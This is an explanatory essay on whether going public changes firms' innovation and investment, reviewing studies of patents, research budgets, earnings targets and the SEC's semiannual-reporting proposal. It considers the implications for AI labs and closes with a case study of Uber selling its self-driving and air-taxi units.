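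The listed firms also hired more inventors from outside, and these new hires did better work than the inventors who stayed. The share of listed firms that bought at least one company rose from 9% in the three years before listing to 66% in the five years after, while among firms that withdrew it rose from 10% to 24%. In the published article, patents acquired through these purchases made up almost a third of the listed firms' portfolios over the five years after listing, and they were better than the patents the firms produced themselves.

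Buying technology that already works fits the incentives view from the economic models, though the firms also had more money to spend. Quality clearly dropped only among firms that did not buy technology, so buying it doesn't seem to have crowded out in-house research. Andrews noted that Google had bought 100 companies since its 2004 listing. Some of what a listed firm loses in its own laboratories therefore moves to start-ups, which may later sell it back to the firm.

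Bernstein also looked at firms whose chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. Citations at these firms fell by about 20% after listing, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero, compared with 64% at firms where someone else held the chair. This is only suggestive evidence for founder control, because the sample is smaller (the board data start in 1996) and boards don't choose their chairs at random. A chief executive who also chairs the board may well be a founder with a strong record, whose firm would have done better anyway.

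Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, applied the same design to the whole workforce, using US Census records on 3,400 firms that filed between 1992 and early 2006. Listing increased employment by about 23% a year for three years compared with withdrawing. Employment grew faster outside a firm's main industry than inside it. This would be consistent with Bernstein's finding that patents covered fewer technologies if firms add sales, services and acquired businesses while their own researchers stick to what they know.

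Babina and colleagues also counted the staff who left within three years for one of the five best-paid jobs at a start-up. The average across all the firms was 2.3%, and they estimated that listing raised the rate by 5.3 percentage points. The departures came mainly from younger and better-paid staff and were most common in high technology. They interpret this as a sign that listed firms become less interested in experiments, so people who like experiments leave. Alternatively, staff may leave because they can finally sell their shares and use the money to start a company. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the worker-level records cover 31 states that don't include California or Massachusetts.

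The 5.3 points also can't apply to every firm. About 77% of the firms listed, so if listing had added 5.3 points at each of them, the overall average would have been at least 4%, even if nobody would have left without a listing. Either the estimate is too high or the effect is concentrated in firms whose decision to list could be changed by a market dip. Babina and colleagues warn that their estimates describe only those firms.

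### Biotechnology and the cost of disclosure

Aggarwal and Hsu (2014), in *Entrepreneurial Exits and Innovation*, followed 476 venture-backed American biotechnology firms founded between 1980 and 2000 until 2006. Biotechnology suits this kind of study because its firms patent almost anything that matters. The sample included firms that were acquired, a common alternative to listing that most studies leave out.

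One study used three methods to compare firms that listed, were acquired or stayed private. The first matched each firm with similar firms that had neither listed nor sold. The second used firms that had abandoned a listing because of an unstable market, as confirmed by news reports. The third used whether listings or takeovers were popular in the industry at the time. Patents were most cited when firms stayed private and least cited when they listed, with acquired firms in between. The number of patents fell after a listing and rose after an acquisition, perhaps because managers inside a larger company want visible results each year.

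Aggarwal and Hsu's main explanation is disclosure. Listed companies must publish their projects' progress, which competitors can also read, and managers who expect to report every quarter may choose projects that show steady progress. Secrecy matters most in early drug research, and listed firms with many drugs at that stage did worse when more analysts followed them. Firms bought by private companies also did better than firms bought by listed ones. Aggarwal and Hsu couldn't tell whether the damage came from competitors reading the reports or from managers choosing safer projects. They disagree with Bernstein in ruling out the departure of inventors as the main cause.

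Some firms can keep commercial details secret after listing. Tom Perkins, who chaired the biotechnology company Genentech when it listed in 1980, recalled that details of its contracts with the drug company Eli Lilly "were literally inked out in the SEC files."

Studies disagree about how a listing affects the number of patents. Bernstein found no change, Aggarwal and Hsu found a fall, and a study of medical device firms by Wu, which Aggarwal and Hsu cite, found a rise. All three found that quality fell. Wies and Moorman (2015), in *Going Public*, found a similar pattern in product launches. Newly listed firms launched more products, with more variety, but fewer of them were breakthroughs. Babina and colleagues, however, call the patent evidence mixed and cite work by Acharya and Xu in which access to public markets improved innovation.

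### Higher profits in Europe

*The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) compared completed and withdrawn listings in 16 European countries, again using market returns as the source of chance variation in which firms listed. The sample included nearly 3,500 companies that began the process in the two decades after 1997, according to Bayes Business School's *Study finds listing is a shot in the arm for profitability*. Listing made firms more profitable and increased their sales per employee. It also led them to open subsidiaries and move into more countries.

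Earlier researchers had mostly found that profits fall after a listing. The selection effect would produce this result if firms list in their best years, which shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. In the 2021 version, *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Performance and Commercialization Strategy*, the gains were larger in industries that depend on outside finance and in countries that protect investors better. Larrain and colleagues concluded that listing moves firms towards commercialisation, or putting more effort into selling what they have.

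The change in these firms' accounts could be the same one that Bernstein saw in patents. He offered three explanations for his results: managers of listed firms avoid risk, private owners take too much of it, or new capital lets a firm sell products that it previously could only develop. The European findings favour the third, because expansion into new countries doesn't look like managers cutting investment to meet a target. But higher profits over a few years don't rule out the loss of innovation that Bernstein's citations suggest, because they wouldn't show whether firms had stopped attempting breakthroughs.

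### How far this applies to AI labs

These estimates describe firms whose listing depended on whether the market dipped, and the frontier labs don't seem to be among them. Anthropic raised its price during the offering and began trading on a day when the Nasdaq fell, so it would probably have listed in any market short of a crash. Labs that stay private tend to do so because private investors will fund them. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, withdrew plans for a US listing shortly after it raised $1.1 billion privately, and Josef Schuster of the investment firm IPOX attributed the withdrawal to the funding round rather than a weak market. Bernstein's method is designed to set aside withdrawals of this kind.

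Bernstein checked whether his results came from an unusual minority of firms. When he used only the most extreme market movements, which change the plans of many more firms, the estimate stayed about the same, making it more plausible that the effect holds for a wide range of firms of that period. But the typical firm in the Census study had 467 employees and was nine years old, and for such a firm withdrawing often meant doing without the money. A lab that can raise tens of billions privately might benefit less from the financing a listing brings, but it would face much the same pressures from disclosure and a daily share price.

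Patents are also a poor measure of AI research. Babina and colleagues point out that patenting is a business decision, which can change when a firm lists, and that patents capture only some kinds of invention. Labs keep many training methods secret and publish others in papers or release them in products, so a lab could make a major advance without patenting it. Citations take years to accumulate, which is a long time in this field. A better study would use papers, model releases and the share of computing power that goes to research with no immediate product, though labs rarely publish that share.

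Departures and acquisitions are easier to track than changes in the research itself. If the older pattern held, Anthropic would keep producing plenty of research, lose some of its most inventive people to start-ups and buy more companies. Its staff could sell some shares from the first day, so they had the money to leave early. Bernstein found a gap only from the second year after filing, so a difference in the research would be unlikely to show before the second half of 2027. Even then, the selection effect would return, because Anthropic listed after an exceptionally good run and there is no similar lab that withdrew its listing to compare it with.

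These studies didn't measure whether firms delayed products for safety, and it's unclear what their results imply for safety at AI labs. A shift towards commercialisation might lead a lab to release models sooner, but it might also reduce spending on risky new research, some of which makes models more dangerous. Losing experimental staff could be the more serious problem for a lab with a safety mission if the people who leave are also the most willing to object to a release, but patents and payroll records can't show whether they are.

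## Investment by listed and private firms, and the effect of earnings targets

Patents reflect only a small part of a company's spending. Accounts and tax returns cover more, including machines, buildings and research that never led to a patent. Economists have used these records to test whether listed firms invest less than private ones, and have reached opposite conclusions.

### Machines and buildings

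Most private American firms don't publish their accounts, which delayed this research for years. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, got around this with a new database that covered about 99,000 private firms, according to NYU Stern's *The Cost of Going Public*. With more than 400,000 firm-years of data from 2001 to 2011, they compared private firms with listed firms of similar size in the same industry, mainly on growth in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery.

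The private firms invested substantially more and were about four times as responsive to new opportunities. The economists judged opportunities mostly by sales growth, because private firms have no share price to indicate their prospects. For instance, if a jump in sales led a private firm to raise its investment from 5% of its assets to 7%, a similar listed firm would go only to about 5.5%. The difference held even during the financial crisis, when one might have expected private firms to be the ones short of money.

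The selection effect could explain some of this, since firms may list once their best opportunities are behind them. To address the problem, Asker and colleagues studied firms whose owners listed only to sell their own shares, so ownership changed but the company raised no money. In the five years before listing, these firms responded more strongly to investment opportunities than they did afterwards, when they behaved like other listed firms. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of listed and private firms, though owners may well sell when they expect the firm's prospects to worsen.

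Managers of listed firms might also invest less because they like a quiet life and nobody is watching closely. If the share price is the reason, Stein's model predicts that the gap between listed and private firms should be widest where prices react most to earnings news. Asker and colleagues found that listed and private firms responded equally to investment opportunities where prices did not react to earnings. The more strongly prices reacted, the less listed firms responded, while private firms' response did not change. Listed firms were also especially unresponsive if they often met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, or if funds that trade quickly held many of their shares.

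### Gas wells

Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, found the reverse in the American natural gas industry, using data on 74,670 individual projects. Gas suits the question because every producer sells nearly the same product, so a rise in its price improves all producers' opportunities at once. Researchers can therefore use the gas price to track those opportunities instead of inferring them from each firm's sales.

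Private producers responded less than listed ones when prices changed. Gilje and Taillard also looked at counties where drillers had just discovered shale gas, which landowners and small producers could hardly have planned for. Private firms again reacted less. They adjusted their cheaper drilling but sold the expensive new shale projects to listed firms. Gilje and Taillard attribute this to financing, because a shale well costs far more than a conventional one and a private producer often can't raise enough money to drill many.

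Song's *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry* followed more than 356,000 decisions to drill oil and gas wells between 2010 and 2023 and found that listed firms had become much less responsive than private ones to rises in the oil price. Shareholders had lost a lot of money on shale drilling in the 2010s, and many then pressed listed producers to pay out cash instead of drilling more. If this pressure was the cause, listing made firms invest more while investors liked shale and less once they no longer did. It would also be hard to call the cutback short-termism, because much of the earlier drilling had been a bad investment.

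### Research budgets

Investment in research is not much like investment in machinery or gas wells. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used a representative sample of US corporate tax returns, which list research spending separately. Listed and private firms invested about the same in physical capital. But relative to their size, listed firms spent roughly 50% more on research than similar private firms, and research's share of their investment was 7.4 percentage points higher.

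Most private firms are small and do no research, so any comparison with listed firms depends on how researchers match the two groups. Feldman and colleagues reweighted the data, counting some firms more heavily than others until the two groups matched. For example, if nine in ten private firms are service businesses that do no research and the tenth is a manufacturer that spends 4% of its assets on it, the private average is 0.4%. If half of listed firms are manufacturers that spend 6% and the rest spend nothing, the listed average is 3%, and listed firms appear to spend more than seven times as much. If private manufacturers also count for half of their group, the private average rises to 2%, and listed firms spend 50% more.

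Reweighting can only correct for differences that appear on a tax return. In an earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), Feldman and colleagues therefore also followed firms that changed status, and found that they put a larger share of their investment into research after listing and a smaller share after going private. This helps, but firms choose when to list or go private, and one that plans to do more research has a good reason to list first. Companies also report research on their tax returns partly to claim a tax credit, and a listed company with a large tax department may be better at claiming it.

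In *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?*, a summary for Columbia Law School, Kawano, Patel and Rao (2018) concluded that policies making it harder to raise money in public markets may reduce research by American firms.

How much outside money firms need may explain some of these conflicting results. Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu's *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017) sorted industries by this need, meaning how far firms' investment exceeds the cash their own business brings in. Listed firms produced more patents than matched private firms, and better and more novel ones, in industries that need a lot of outside money, but they did not do significantly better in industries that can fund their own investment.

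### Why the answers differ

The studies of American firms in general disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different kinds of investment. Asker and colleagues looked at fixed assets and found that private firms invested much more than listed ones. Feldman and colleagues found that listed firms invested more in research, but they found little difference in fixed assets, and on that point the studies do conflict. The two samples probably included different kinds of private firms, since Feldman and colleagues used tax returns, which cover all corporations, while the database Asker and colleagues used covers only some.

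Matching firms by size can also distort the comparison. A typical private firm is far smaller than a typical listed one, so matching by size compares large private firms with unusually small listed ones. A small listed company may have listed in the hope of growing and then failed to. It would look unresponsive next to a healthy private firm of the same size, even if the stock market had nothing to do with it. Large private firms pose the opposite problem, since they are often private because they earn enough to pay for their own investment.

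The remaining explanation, the need for outside money, fits most of the evidence. Private owners can react quickly when the investment is a new delivery van or a second workshop, but they struggle when it is as large as a shale field or ten years of drug research. A frontier lab's investments are also very large, so the work of Acharya and Xu, and of Gilje and Taillard, suggests that a lab should do more research once it lists. But none of the private firms in these samples could have raised as much from private investors as OpenAI has. Access to outside money seems to be the most important difference between listed and private firms, so listing should change the investment of a lab that already has it less than these comparisons imply.

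A firm can also spend more on research while doing less original work. The newly listed firms in Bernstein's study kept producing patents at the same rate, but other inventors cited those patents less. Tax returns don't show whether research money went to new ideas or to slight improvements in existing products.

### How a forecast changes a budget

Comparisons of listed and private firms measure the combined effect of everything that comes with a listing, including the cash, the owners, the disclosure and the share price. Researchers have also studied the pressure to meet earnings targets more directly, by looking at what managers do when they are about to miss one. The target is usually the average of analysts' forecasts for a quarter's earnings per share.

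Accounting rules let a company raise its quarterly profit more by cutting research than by cutting the same amount of spending on machines. A US company normally counts research as a cost in the quarter when it spends the money, but spreads the cost of a machine over the years it will last. If it cancels $12 million of research planned for a quarter, it reports $12 million more profit before tax that quarter. If it cancels a $12 million machine with a ten-year life, it reports only $0.3 million more. Managers who care about this quarter's profit are therefore likely to cut research before machines.

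The comparisons with private firms show nearly the opposite, with listed firms investing less in equipment and more in research. Quarterly targets therefore probably don't explain most of the gap that Asker and colleagues found. Their own explanation is that investors don't know how much a firm ought to invest, so managers may hold back to make the existing business look more profitable than it is. This works even when investors can see every dollar of investment.

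John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), and 78% said they would give up at least a small amount of long-term value to smooth earnings. Four in five said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and just over half would delay a new project even if that meant losing a small amount of value. These shares are high given that executives had reason to present themselves well. But "small" could mean almost nothing, and the survey didn't measure how often executives actually did these things.

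In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), Stephen Terry compared companies that narrowly met their earnings forecast with companies that narrowly missed it. If nobody adjusted spending to hit a target, companies a cent a share above the forecast should look much like those a cent below, because the difference would be luck. Terry found that research spending grew more slowly at the firms that just met the forecast, and that they produced less innovation afterwards. Managers who just missed were paid less, which gave them a personal reason to hit the target.

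He then built a model of the whole economy to measure the overall effect, since other firms might compensate and pressure from investors also restrains managers who would waste money. He estimated that short-termism slows economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers welfare by about 1%. The loss is real, but much smaller than most critics of the stock market have in mind.

A frontier lab under the same pressure to meet an earnings target could want to cut experiments and release what it has in the last weeks of a quarter. A lab that rents computing power for research counts the rent as a cost straight away, so cutting an exploratory training run raises that quarter's profit. Delaying a finished model lowers the quarter's profit because customers can't pay for it yet, and a six-week safety delay can move the first sales into the next quarter. Terry and coauthors had no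 data on release dates, so this is a guess, but decisions about when to release a model may be more exposed to quarterly targets than most long-term decisions are.

### Vesting dates and activist investors

Pay can give chief executives a specific date by which they want to please investors. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that investment grows more slowly when a chief executive's shares are about to vest, and that these chief executives are more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Investors reacted less than usual to these results, which suggests that they partly recognised the short-term motive, as in Stein's model.

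The weakness of that work was that the investment cuts might have been wise. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang, 2022) came closer to an answer by studying share buybacks and takeovers, whose results can be followed for years. Companies did more of both when their chief executive's shares were vesting. Over the next few years, the companies' shares did worse than one would expect if the buybacks and takeovers had been good value, and the chief executives often sold their own shares soon after the company had bought. These findings are harder to reconcile with the view that market pressure merely removes waste. Buybacks and takeovers are also forms of spending, so a manager under pressure to raise the share price won't always do it by cutting.

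Activist investors have a better record on innovation than their critics expect. Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Song Ma and Xuan Tian, in *How Does Hedge Fund Activism Reshape Corporate Innovation?* (2018), followed companies for five years after a hedge fund bought a stake and demanded changes. The companies spent less on research but produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more. The improvement was largest at companies whose research had been spread over many fields. It came partly from moving researchers and selling patents, and the patents that were sold did better under their new owners.

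So these companies narrowed their focus, and their research improved. Brav and colleagues checked whether the funds had simply picked companies that were about to recover, and concluded that they had not. Still, activists usually target established companies whose shares have done badly, and those companies are the most likely to have neglected their laboratories. The example of Etsy, where activists arrived in 2017, suggests that they may also have views on spending that never produces a patent. An AI lab's work on the risks of its own models could look to an activist much like the unfocused research at those companies, because other people get most of the benefit.

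### Would fewer reports help?

If quarterly earnings targets reduce investment, companies that report less often should invest more. Countries have changed their reporting rules often enough to make this testable, and the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal on half-yearly reports, reviews the results.

The strongest evidence for short-termism comes from 1950 to 1970, when American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports, some because the rules changed and some by choice. Arthur Kraft and colleagues, in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), found that investment fell by a large amount when companies began to report more often. Renhui Fu and colleagues found that innovation fell too. But an earlier paper by Fu and colleagues, from 2012, found that more frequent reports made it cheaper for companies to raise money from shareholders,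 which should help investment. The SEC warned against reading too much into this period, because markets, technology and the mix of shareholders have changed so much since.

Britain made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. A 2017 study for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, found that the 2007 rule had no statistically significant effect on investment. But the rule only required companies to describe their position in general terms, and many gave no figures for sales or earnings. Executives at those companies had little reason to cut research to meet a quarterly earnings target. The British result is therefore little evidence about the effect of the American rules, which require companies to publish quarterly earnings.

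British companies' choices after 2014 give some evidence of the demand for quarterly reports. About 91% of British firms still reported quarterly at the end of 2015, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation. By 2017 around 40% of the hundred largest companies on the London exchange had moved to half-yearly reports, and a Goldman Sachs report found no effect on what investors would pay for their shares. Analysts gave less attention to companies that switched and published nothing between their half-yearly reports.

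Results from elsewhere are mixed. Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues found that European companies forced to report quarterly manipulated their operations more, by overproducing or by cutting costs such as research and advertising. In Singapore, only companies above a certain size had to report quarterly, so Peter Kajüter and colleagues compared firms just above and just below the threshold. They found no sign of short-sighted investment decisions, although the rule reduced the value of the smaller firms it covered.

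This is limited evidence for a policy, and the SEC didn't claim otherwise. Its economists thought that fewer reports might ease short-term pressure but would be less likely to change investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. They suspected that executive pay and the forecasts companies issue about themselves might matter more. A 2014 model by Frank Gigler and colleagues also gives a theoretical reason for caution. In the model, frequent reports can make managers short-sighted but discourage them from starting bad projects, so the best frequency depends on which problem a company has.

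### The American proposal in late 2026

The SEC estimated that a company would save $198,000 a year in direct costs by replacing its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. That saving could matter to a small biotechnology company with no sales, but it is trivial for a company the size of Anthropic.

Supporters of semiannual reporting include FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investing. It told the SEC that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors, and that listing has become unattractive because private companies disclose so much less. CFA Institute's *The New SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal* (2026) reports that several large drug companies argued that drug development takes years and that investors care more about trial results than quarterly results. That argument would suit an AI lab quite well,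 since investors probably learn more from a new model than from a quarter's accounts.

However, the companies that want to switch plan to keep announcing quarterly earnings. A committee of about 50 senior accountants at very large American companies surveyed its members, and 58% said they would most likely choose half-yearly reports. All of them said they would keep publishing quarterly earnings releases, according to the CFA Institute. Larger companies already issue such a release with more than 92% of their quarterly and annual reports. Analysts would still forecast each quarter's earnings and managers would still try to meet the forecasts, so the change would remove some paperwork and an accountant's review but leave most of the pressure. It would also give economists a poor test of the effect of quarterly targets, because the companies that switched would still have them.

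Investors mostly oppose letting companies choose how often to report. About 70% of more than 2,500 CFA Institute members surveyed were against it. By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters to the SEC were also against it, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The SEC does not decide by counting letters, though, and a detailed letter from a large company may carry more weight than thousands of short ones.

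The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late November. If it does, companies could start reporting half-yearly as soon as 2027. According to *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 24 November 2026), a group of Wharton professors think that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Few commissioners are left to disagree with the proposal, because the SEC has had only two of its five since 2 October, neither of them a Democrat (Behar, 2026, *A one-person quorum*). Behar opposes the proposal as part of a wider cut in what companies must tell their shareholders.

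### Kaplan's objection

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, thinks most of this worry is misplaced. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he noted that critics have been making the same complaint since around 1980. If American companies had underinvested for that long, their profits should have suffered by now. Yet profits were close to record levels as a share of the economy.

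Kaplan also looked at share prices. If investors cared only about the next few quarters, they would not pay much for profits ten years away, and share prices should be low compared with current earnings. For most of the past few decades, these prices have been high by historical standards. Venture capital is also evidence that investors value distant profits. Venture investors back companies that will lose money for years and count on selling them later, often through a listing, which they could not do if public investors refused to buy companies without profits. A later example is Anthropic's listing, in which investors bid up the shares despite the company's huge paper losses.

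This is a strong argument against the view that stock-market investors look no further than the next quarter. It is weaker against the smaller effects that Terry and Edmans measured. If short-termism cut growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, the economy would be less than 2% smaller after 35 years, too small a difference to see in a chart of profits. Profits can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as weaker competition or lower taxes. The number of listed American companies more than halved after 1997, as Asker and colleagues note, so some of the firms that a listing would have hurt most may have avoided one.

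Kaplan's evidence is also about returns to shareholders. Investors who value distant profits correctly will fund a lab's ten-year research programme, which should reassure people who fear that Anthropic will narrow its research. But they may not reward the lab for holding back a dangerous model, because most of the benefit would go to people other than shareholders.

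## Uber: from self-driving cars and air taxis to rides and deliveries

Kaplan's argument rests on averages across thousands of companies, which could hide a few that gave up something valuable. Uber is a common example. When it listed in May 2019, it was building self-driving cars and planning a network of flying taxis. By January 2021 it had passed both projects to other companies and was concentrating on rides and food deliveries. But by then Uber had also replaced its chief executive, one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian, and it had lost most of its rides to the pandemic. Any of these might have ended the projects without a listing.

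### What Uber told investors in 2019

Uber published its prospectus on 11 April 2019. *Uber sets IPO in motion, seeks to 'ignite opportunity'* (Charpentrat and Lever, 2019) highlighted the company's mission to ignite opportunity by setting the world in motion. That mission covers almost any business that moves people or goods, so closing a project would hardly conflict with it. Uber's plans were more specific, so they are a better test of whether it changed course.

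In the final prospectus of 9 May, Uber (2019) called self-driving technology the future of transportation. Its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, started in Pittsburgh in 2015 with 40 researchers. By 2019 it had more than 1,000 employees and had built over 250 vehicles. Uber expected a long period in which self-driving cars would handle easy trips, such as a well-mapped route in good weather, while people drove the rest. It thought its own network was the natural place to combine the two. It also expected some competitors to commercialize self-driving cars first, and noted that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, already ran a commercial service. The air-taxi project, Uber Elevate, aimed to carry passengers between suburbs and cities in small electric aircraft that take off vertically. Partner companies would supply the aircraft.

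Uber spent $457 million in 2018 on research for the self-driving unit and its other technology programmes, including Elevate. That was 30% of its research budget, but only about 3% of its total costs and 15% of its $3.0 billion operating loss, so closing the self-driving unit and Elevate would not have made Uber profitable. However, rides and meals had only about $0.9 billion left after their direct costs, and the long-term projects used about half of that. Uber expected to spend more on them.

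In April 2019 Toyota, SoftBank's Vision Fund and the car-parts maker Denso agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit for a 13.8% stake, which valued the unit at $7.25 billion. Toyota also agreed to contribute up to $300 million more over three years.

Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, wrote in his letter to investors that Uber would make "short-term financial sacrifices where we see clear long-term benefits". Making "big bold bets" was one of its eight cultural norms. But Uber also cautioned that the new technologies might never pay off and that its recently hired executives might change the company's focus. People who bought shares at the listing could therefore have learned that self-driving would be expensive and might fail.

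Uber was still expanding in many directions at this point. It had bought Jump, a bike-sharing company, in 2018. In March 2019 it agreed to pay $3.1 billion for Careem, a ride-hailing company in the Middle East, and announced that its freight business would expand into Europe. A sceptical column by Ovide (2019) was titled *Uber is huge, sprawling and still entirely unproven*.

### A weak share price and a deadline for profit

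Uber sold 180 million shares at $45 each, for $8.1 billion, and PayPal agreed to buy another $500 million privately. At that price, the shares outstanding after the sale were worth about $76 billion. Private investors had valued the company at the same figure in August 2018, and Uber was reportedly hoping for $90 billion to $100 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Uber files for an estimated $10 billion IPO* (2019). The shares closed at $41.57 on their first day, 10 May.

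Uber's shares were about 30% below the listing price by November 2019, according to a press article that the blog swejosh7 (2019) reposted. Khosrowshahi had by then laid off more than 1,000 people in three rounds and told staff that teams were too big. The layoffs mostly affected marketing, product and support staff, though the third round also reached the self-driving unit. Managers were arguing over expense reports. Uber started cutting costs months before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't have been the reason it started.

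Khosrowshahi also promised investors in November 2019 that Uber would make a profit for the full year 2021, and in February 2020 he moved the target up to the last quarter of 2020. By profit he meant adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation, stock-based pay and several other costs. Uber lost $1.8 billion by this measure in 2018, compared with an operating loss of $3.0 billion.

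The choice of measure mattered for the long-term projects. Adjusted EBITDA counts a company's own research spending as an expense, but Uber's definition leaves out its share of the results of companies in which it holds a minority stake, and any changes in the value of those stakes. If Uber spends $400 million a year on its own self-driving unit, its adjusted result is $400 million worse every year. If it instead pays $400 million once for a minority stake in someone else's self-driving company, its adjusted result doesn't change, although it has spent as much cash in the first year. A chief executive who has promised an adjusted profit by a certain date therefore has a reason to move research into a company that someone else controls. Analog Devices seems to have done much the same in the 1980s, in Stein's example.

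Investors could also see which projects stood in the way of a profit. In its results for the last quarter of 2019, Uber reported its self-driving and other technology programmes separately, with $25 million of revenue, all from Toyota.

### The cuts of May 2020

Uber's rides fell by 80% in April 2020. Fortune's *Uber is laying off 3,700 and signals more cuts to come* (2020) reports that on 6 May the company announced it would cut 3,700 jobs, or 14% of its staff, and close 180 service centres for drivers. A day later Uber led a $170 million investment in the scooter company Lime and handed over its Jump bikes and scooters as part of the deal. On 18 May it cut another 3,000 jobs, which brought the total to about a quarter of its staff, and said it would close or combine 45 offices.

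Uber also closed two small units that day. One was an incubator for new product ideas, launched the year before. The other was AI Labs, a research group founded in 2016, which SiliconANGLE's *Uber lets 3,000 more employees go* (2020) describes as separate from the self-driving group. AI Labs did basic research in machine learning and published much of it, so it was the part of Uber most like the exploratory side of a frontier lab. Several of its researchers went to OpenAI. Fortune (2020) described Uber as "jettisoning just about everything except its rides and deliveries lines".

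Khosrowshahi told employees that Uber had to become a business that "no longer relies on new capital or investors to keep growing", and he dismissed the idea that he was trying to appease investors, according to TechCentral. He had an obvious reason to deny it, but a sensible manager of a private company that had lost most of its rides would also want to rely less on investors. Uber expected the cuts to save $1 billion a year, and its shares rose 8% to $35.27, TechCentral reported. Some of that rise came from the wider US market, which went up about 3% that day on early results from a vaccine trial.

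Deliveries were growing while rides collapsed. According to Fortune (2020), Khosrowshahi told staff that Uber no longer needed to look far for its next big opportunity because it was "sitting right on top of one", the food business. In July Uber agreed to buy Postmates, a rival delivery company, for $2.65 billion in shares. In October the investment firm Greenbriar agreed to buy a $500 million stake in the freight business, with Uber keeping majority ownership, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020).

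The self-driving unit survived these cuts, though it reportedly lost some staff. In May, Khosrowshahi still said it "has always been a long-term investment", according to Silicon Republic's *Uber is closing 45 offices and cutting a further 3,000 jobs* (2020). He agreed to sell the unit less than seven months later.

### Paying a rival to take the self-driving unit

On 7 December 2020, Uber told the SEC that Aurora Innovation, a self-driving start-up backed by Amazon, would take over Uber's self-driving unit through a series of mergers, and that Uber would invest $400 million in cash in Aurora (Uber, 2020). The reported price was $4 billion, all in Aurora shares (SiliconANGLE, 2020). Aurora was worth $10 billion after the deal. Uber received 26% of the company, and Uber, the unit's other investors and its employees together received 40%, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to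 Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020).

The headline price makes the deal look better for Uber than it was. Uber's 26% stake was worth $2.6 billion, but it paid $400 million in cash for part of that, so it got about $2.2 billion for its share of the unit. Twenty months earlier, that share had been worth about $6.25 billion. Even $2.2 billion assumes that Aurora was worth $10 billion, a figure both companies had reasons to prefer. Investors had valued Aurora at $2.5 billion in 2019, according to *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020). If the 60% that Aurora's existing owners kept was still worth only $2.5 billion, the merged company was worth about $4.2 billion and Uber's stake about $1.1 billion, including its own $400 million.

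The $400 million was less than Uber had spent on these programmes in 2018 alone, so the deal would save it cash within about a year. The deal also took the unit's costs out of the adjusted result. About 1,200 staff were due to move to Aurora, which would work with Uber to bring self-driving cars to Uber's network, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). Uber's project was about carrying passengers, but Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told the Associated Press that his company planned to start with trucks, in a report carried by Transport Topics (2020).

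A day after the Aurora announcement, Uber agreed to transfer Elevate to Joby Aviation, which was developing an electric air taxi, and to invest $75 million in Joby. In a statement quoted in Morrison & Foerster's *2020 M&A Annual Review*, Khosrowshahi said the deal would bring the technology to market faster. Both deals closed in January 2021, according to the results Uber (2021) published the next month.

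Uber reported its first adjusted profit, $8 million, in the third quarter of 2021. At the 2018 rate, the self-driving and air-taxi programmes would have cost about $114 million that quarter, so Uber would probably have reported another adjusted loss if it had kept them. Whatever part the pandemic played, selling them helped Khosrowshahi deliver the adjusted profit he had promised investors, though three quarters late.

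### The crash, the new chief executive and the pandemic

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Uber suspended its tests on public roads for several months. The crash and a lawsuit by Waymo over stolen trade secrets, which Uber had settled the month before, delayed the programme, damaged its reputation and probably lowered its value to a later buyer. But the crash alone didn't make Uber give up the programme, because a year later Toyota, Denso and SoftBank invested in the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, and Uber planned to spend more on it.

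The suspension is also the only decision in this history that resembles a deliberate slowdown. Uber was still private when it suspended testing, after somebody had died. It called the suspension voluntary, although Arizona's governor also barred it from testing in the state. Uber later sold the unit because of its cost, so the sale doesn't show whether public shareholders would have tolerated another such delay.

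Khosrowshahi took over in September 2017, and most of his senior team arrived after him. His predecessor, the co-founder Travis Kalanick, had regarded self-driving as essential to Uber's survival, because a rival without drivers to pay could undercut its prices. A new chief executive with no attachment to the self-driving unit would find it easier to sell, but Khosrowshahi kept it for more than three years, raised outside money for it and bought Jump in his first year. He seems to have been willing to back long-term projects until something other than the company's leadership changed.

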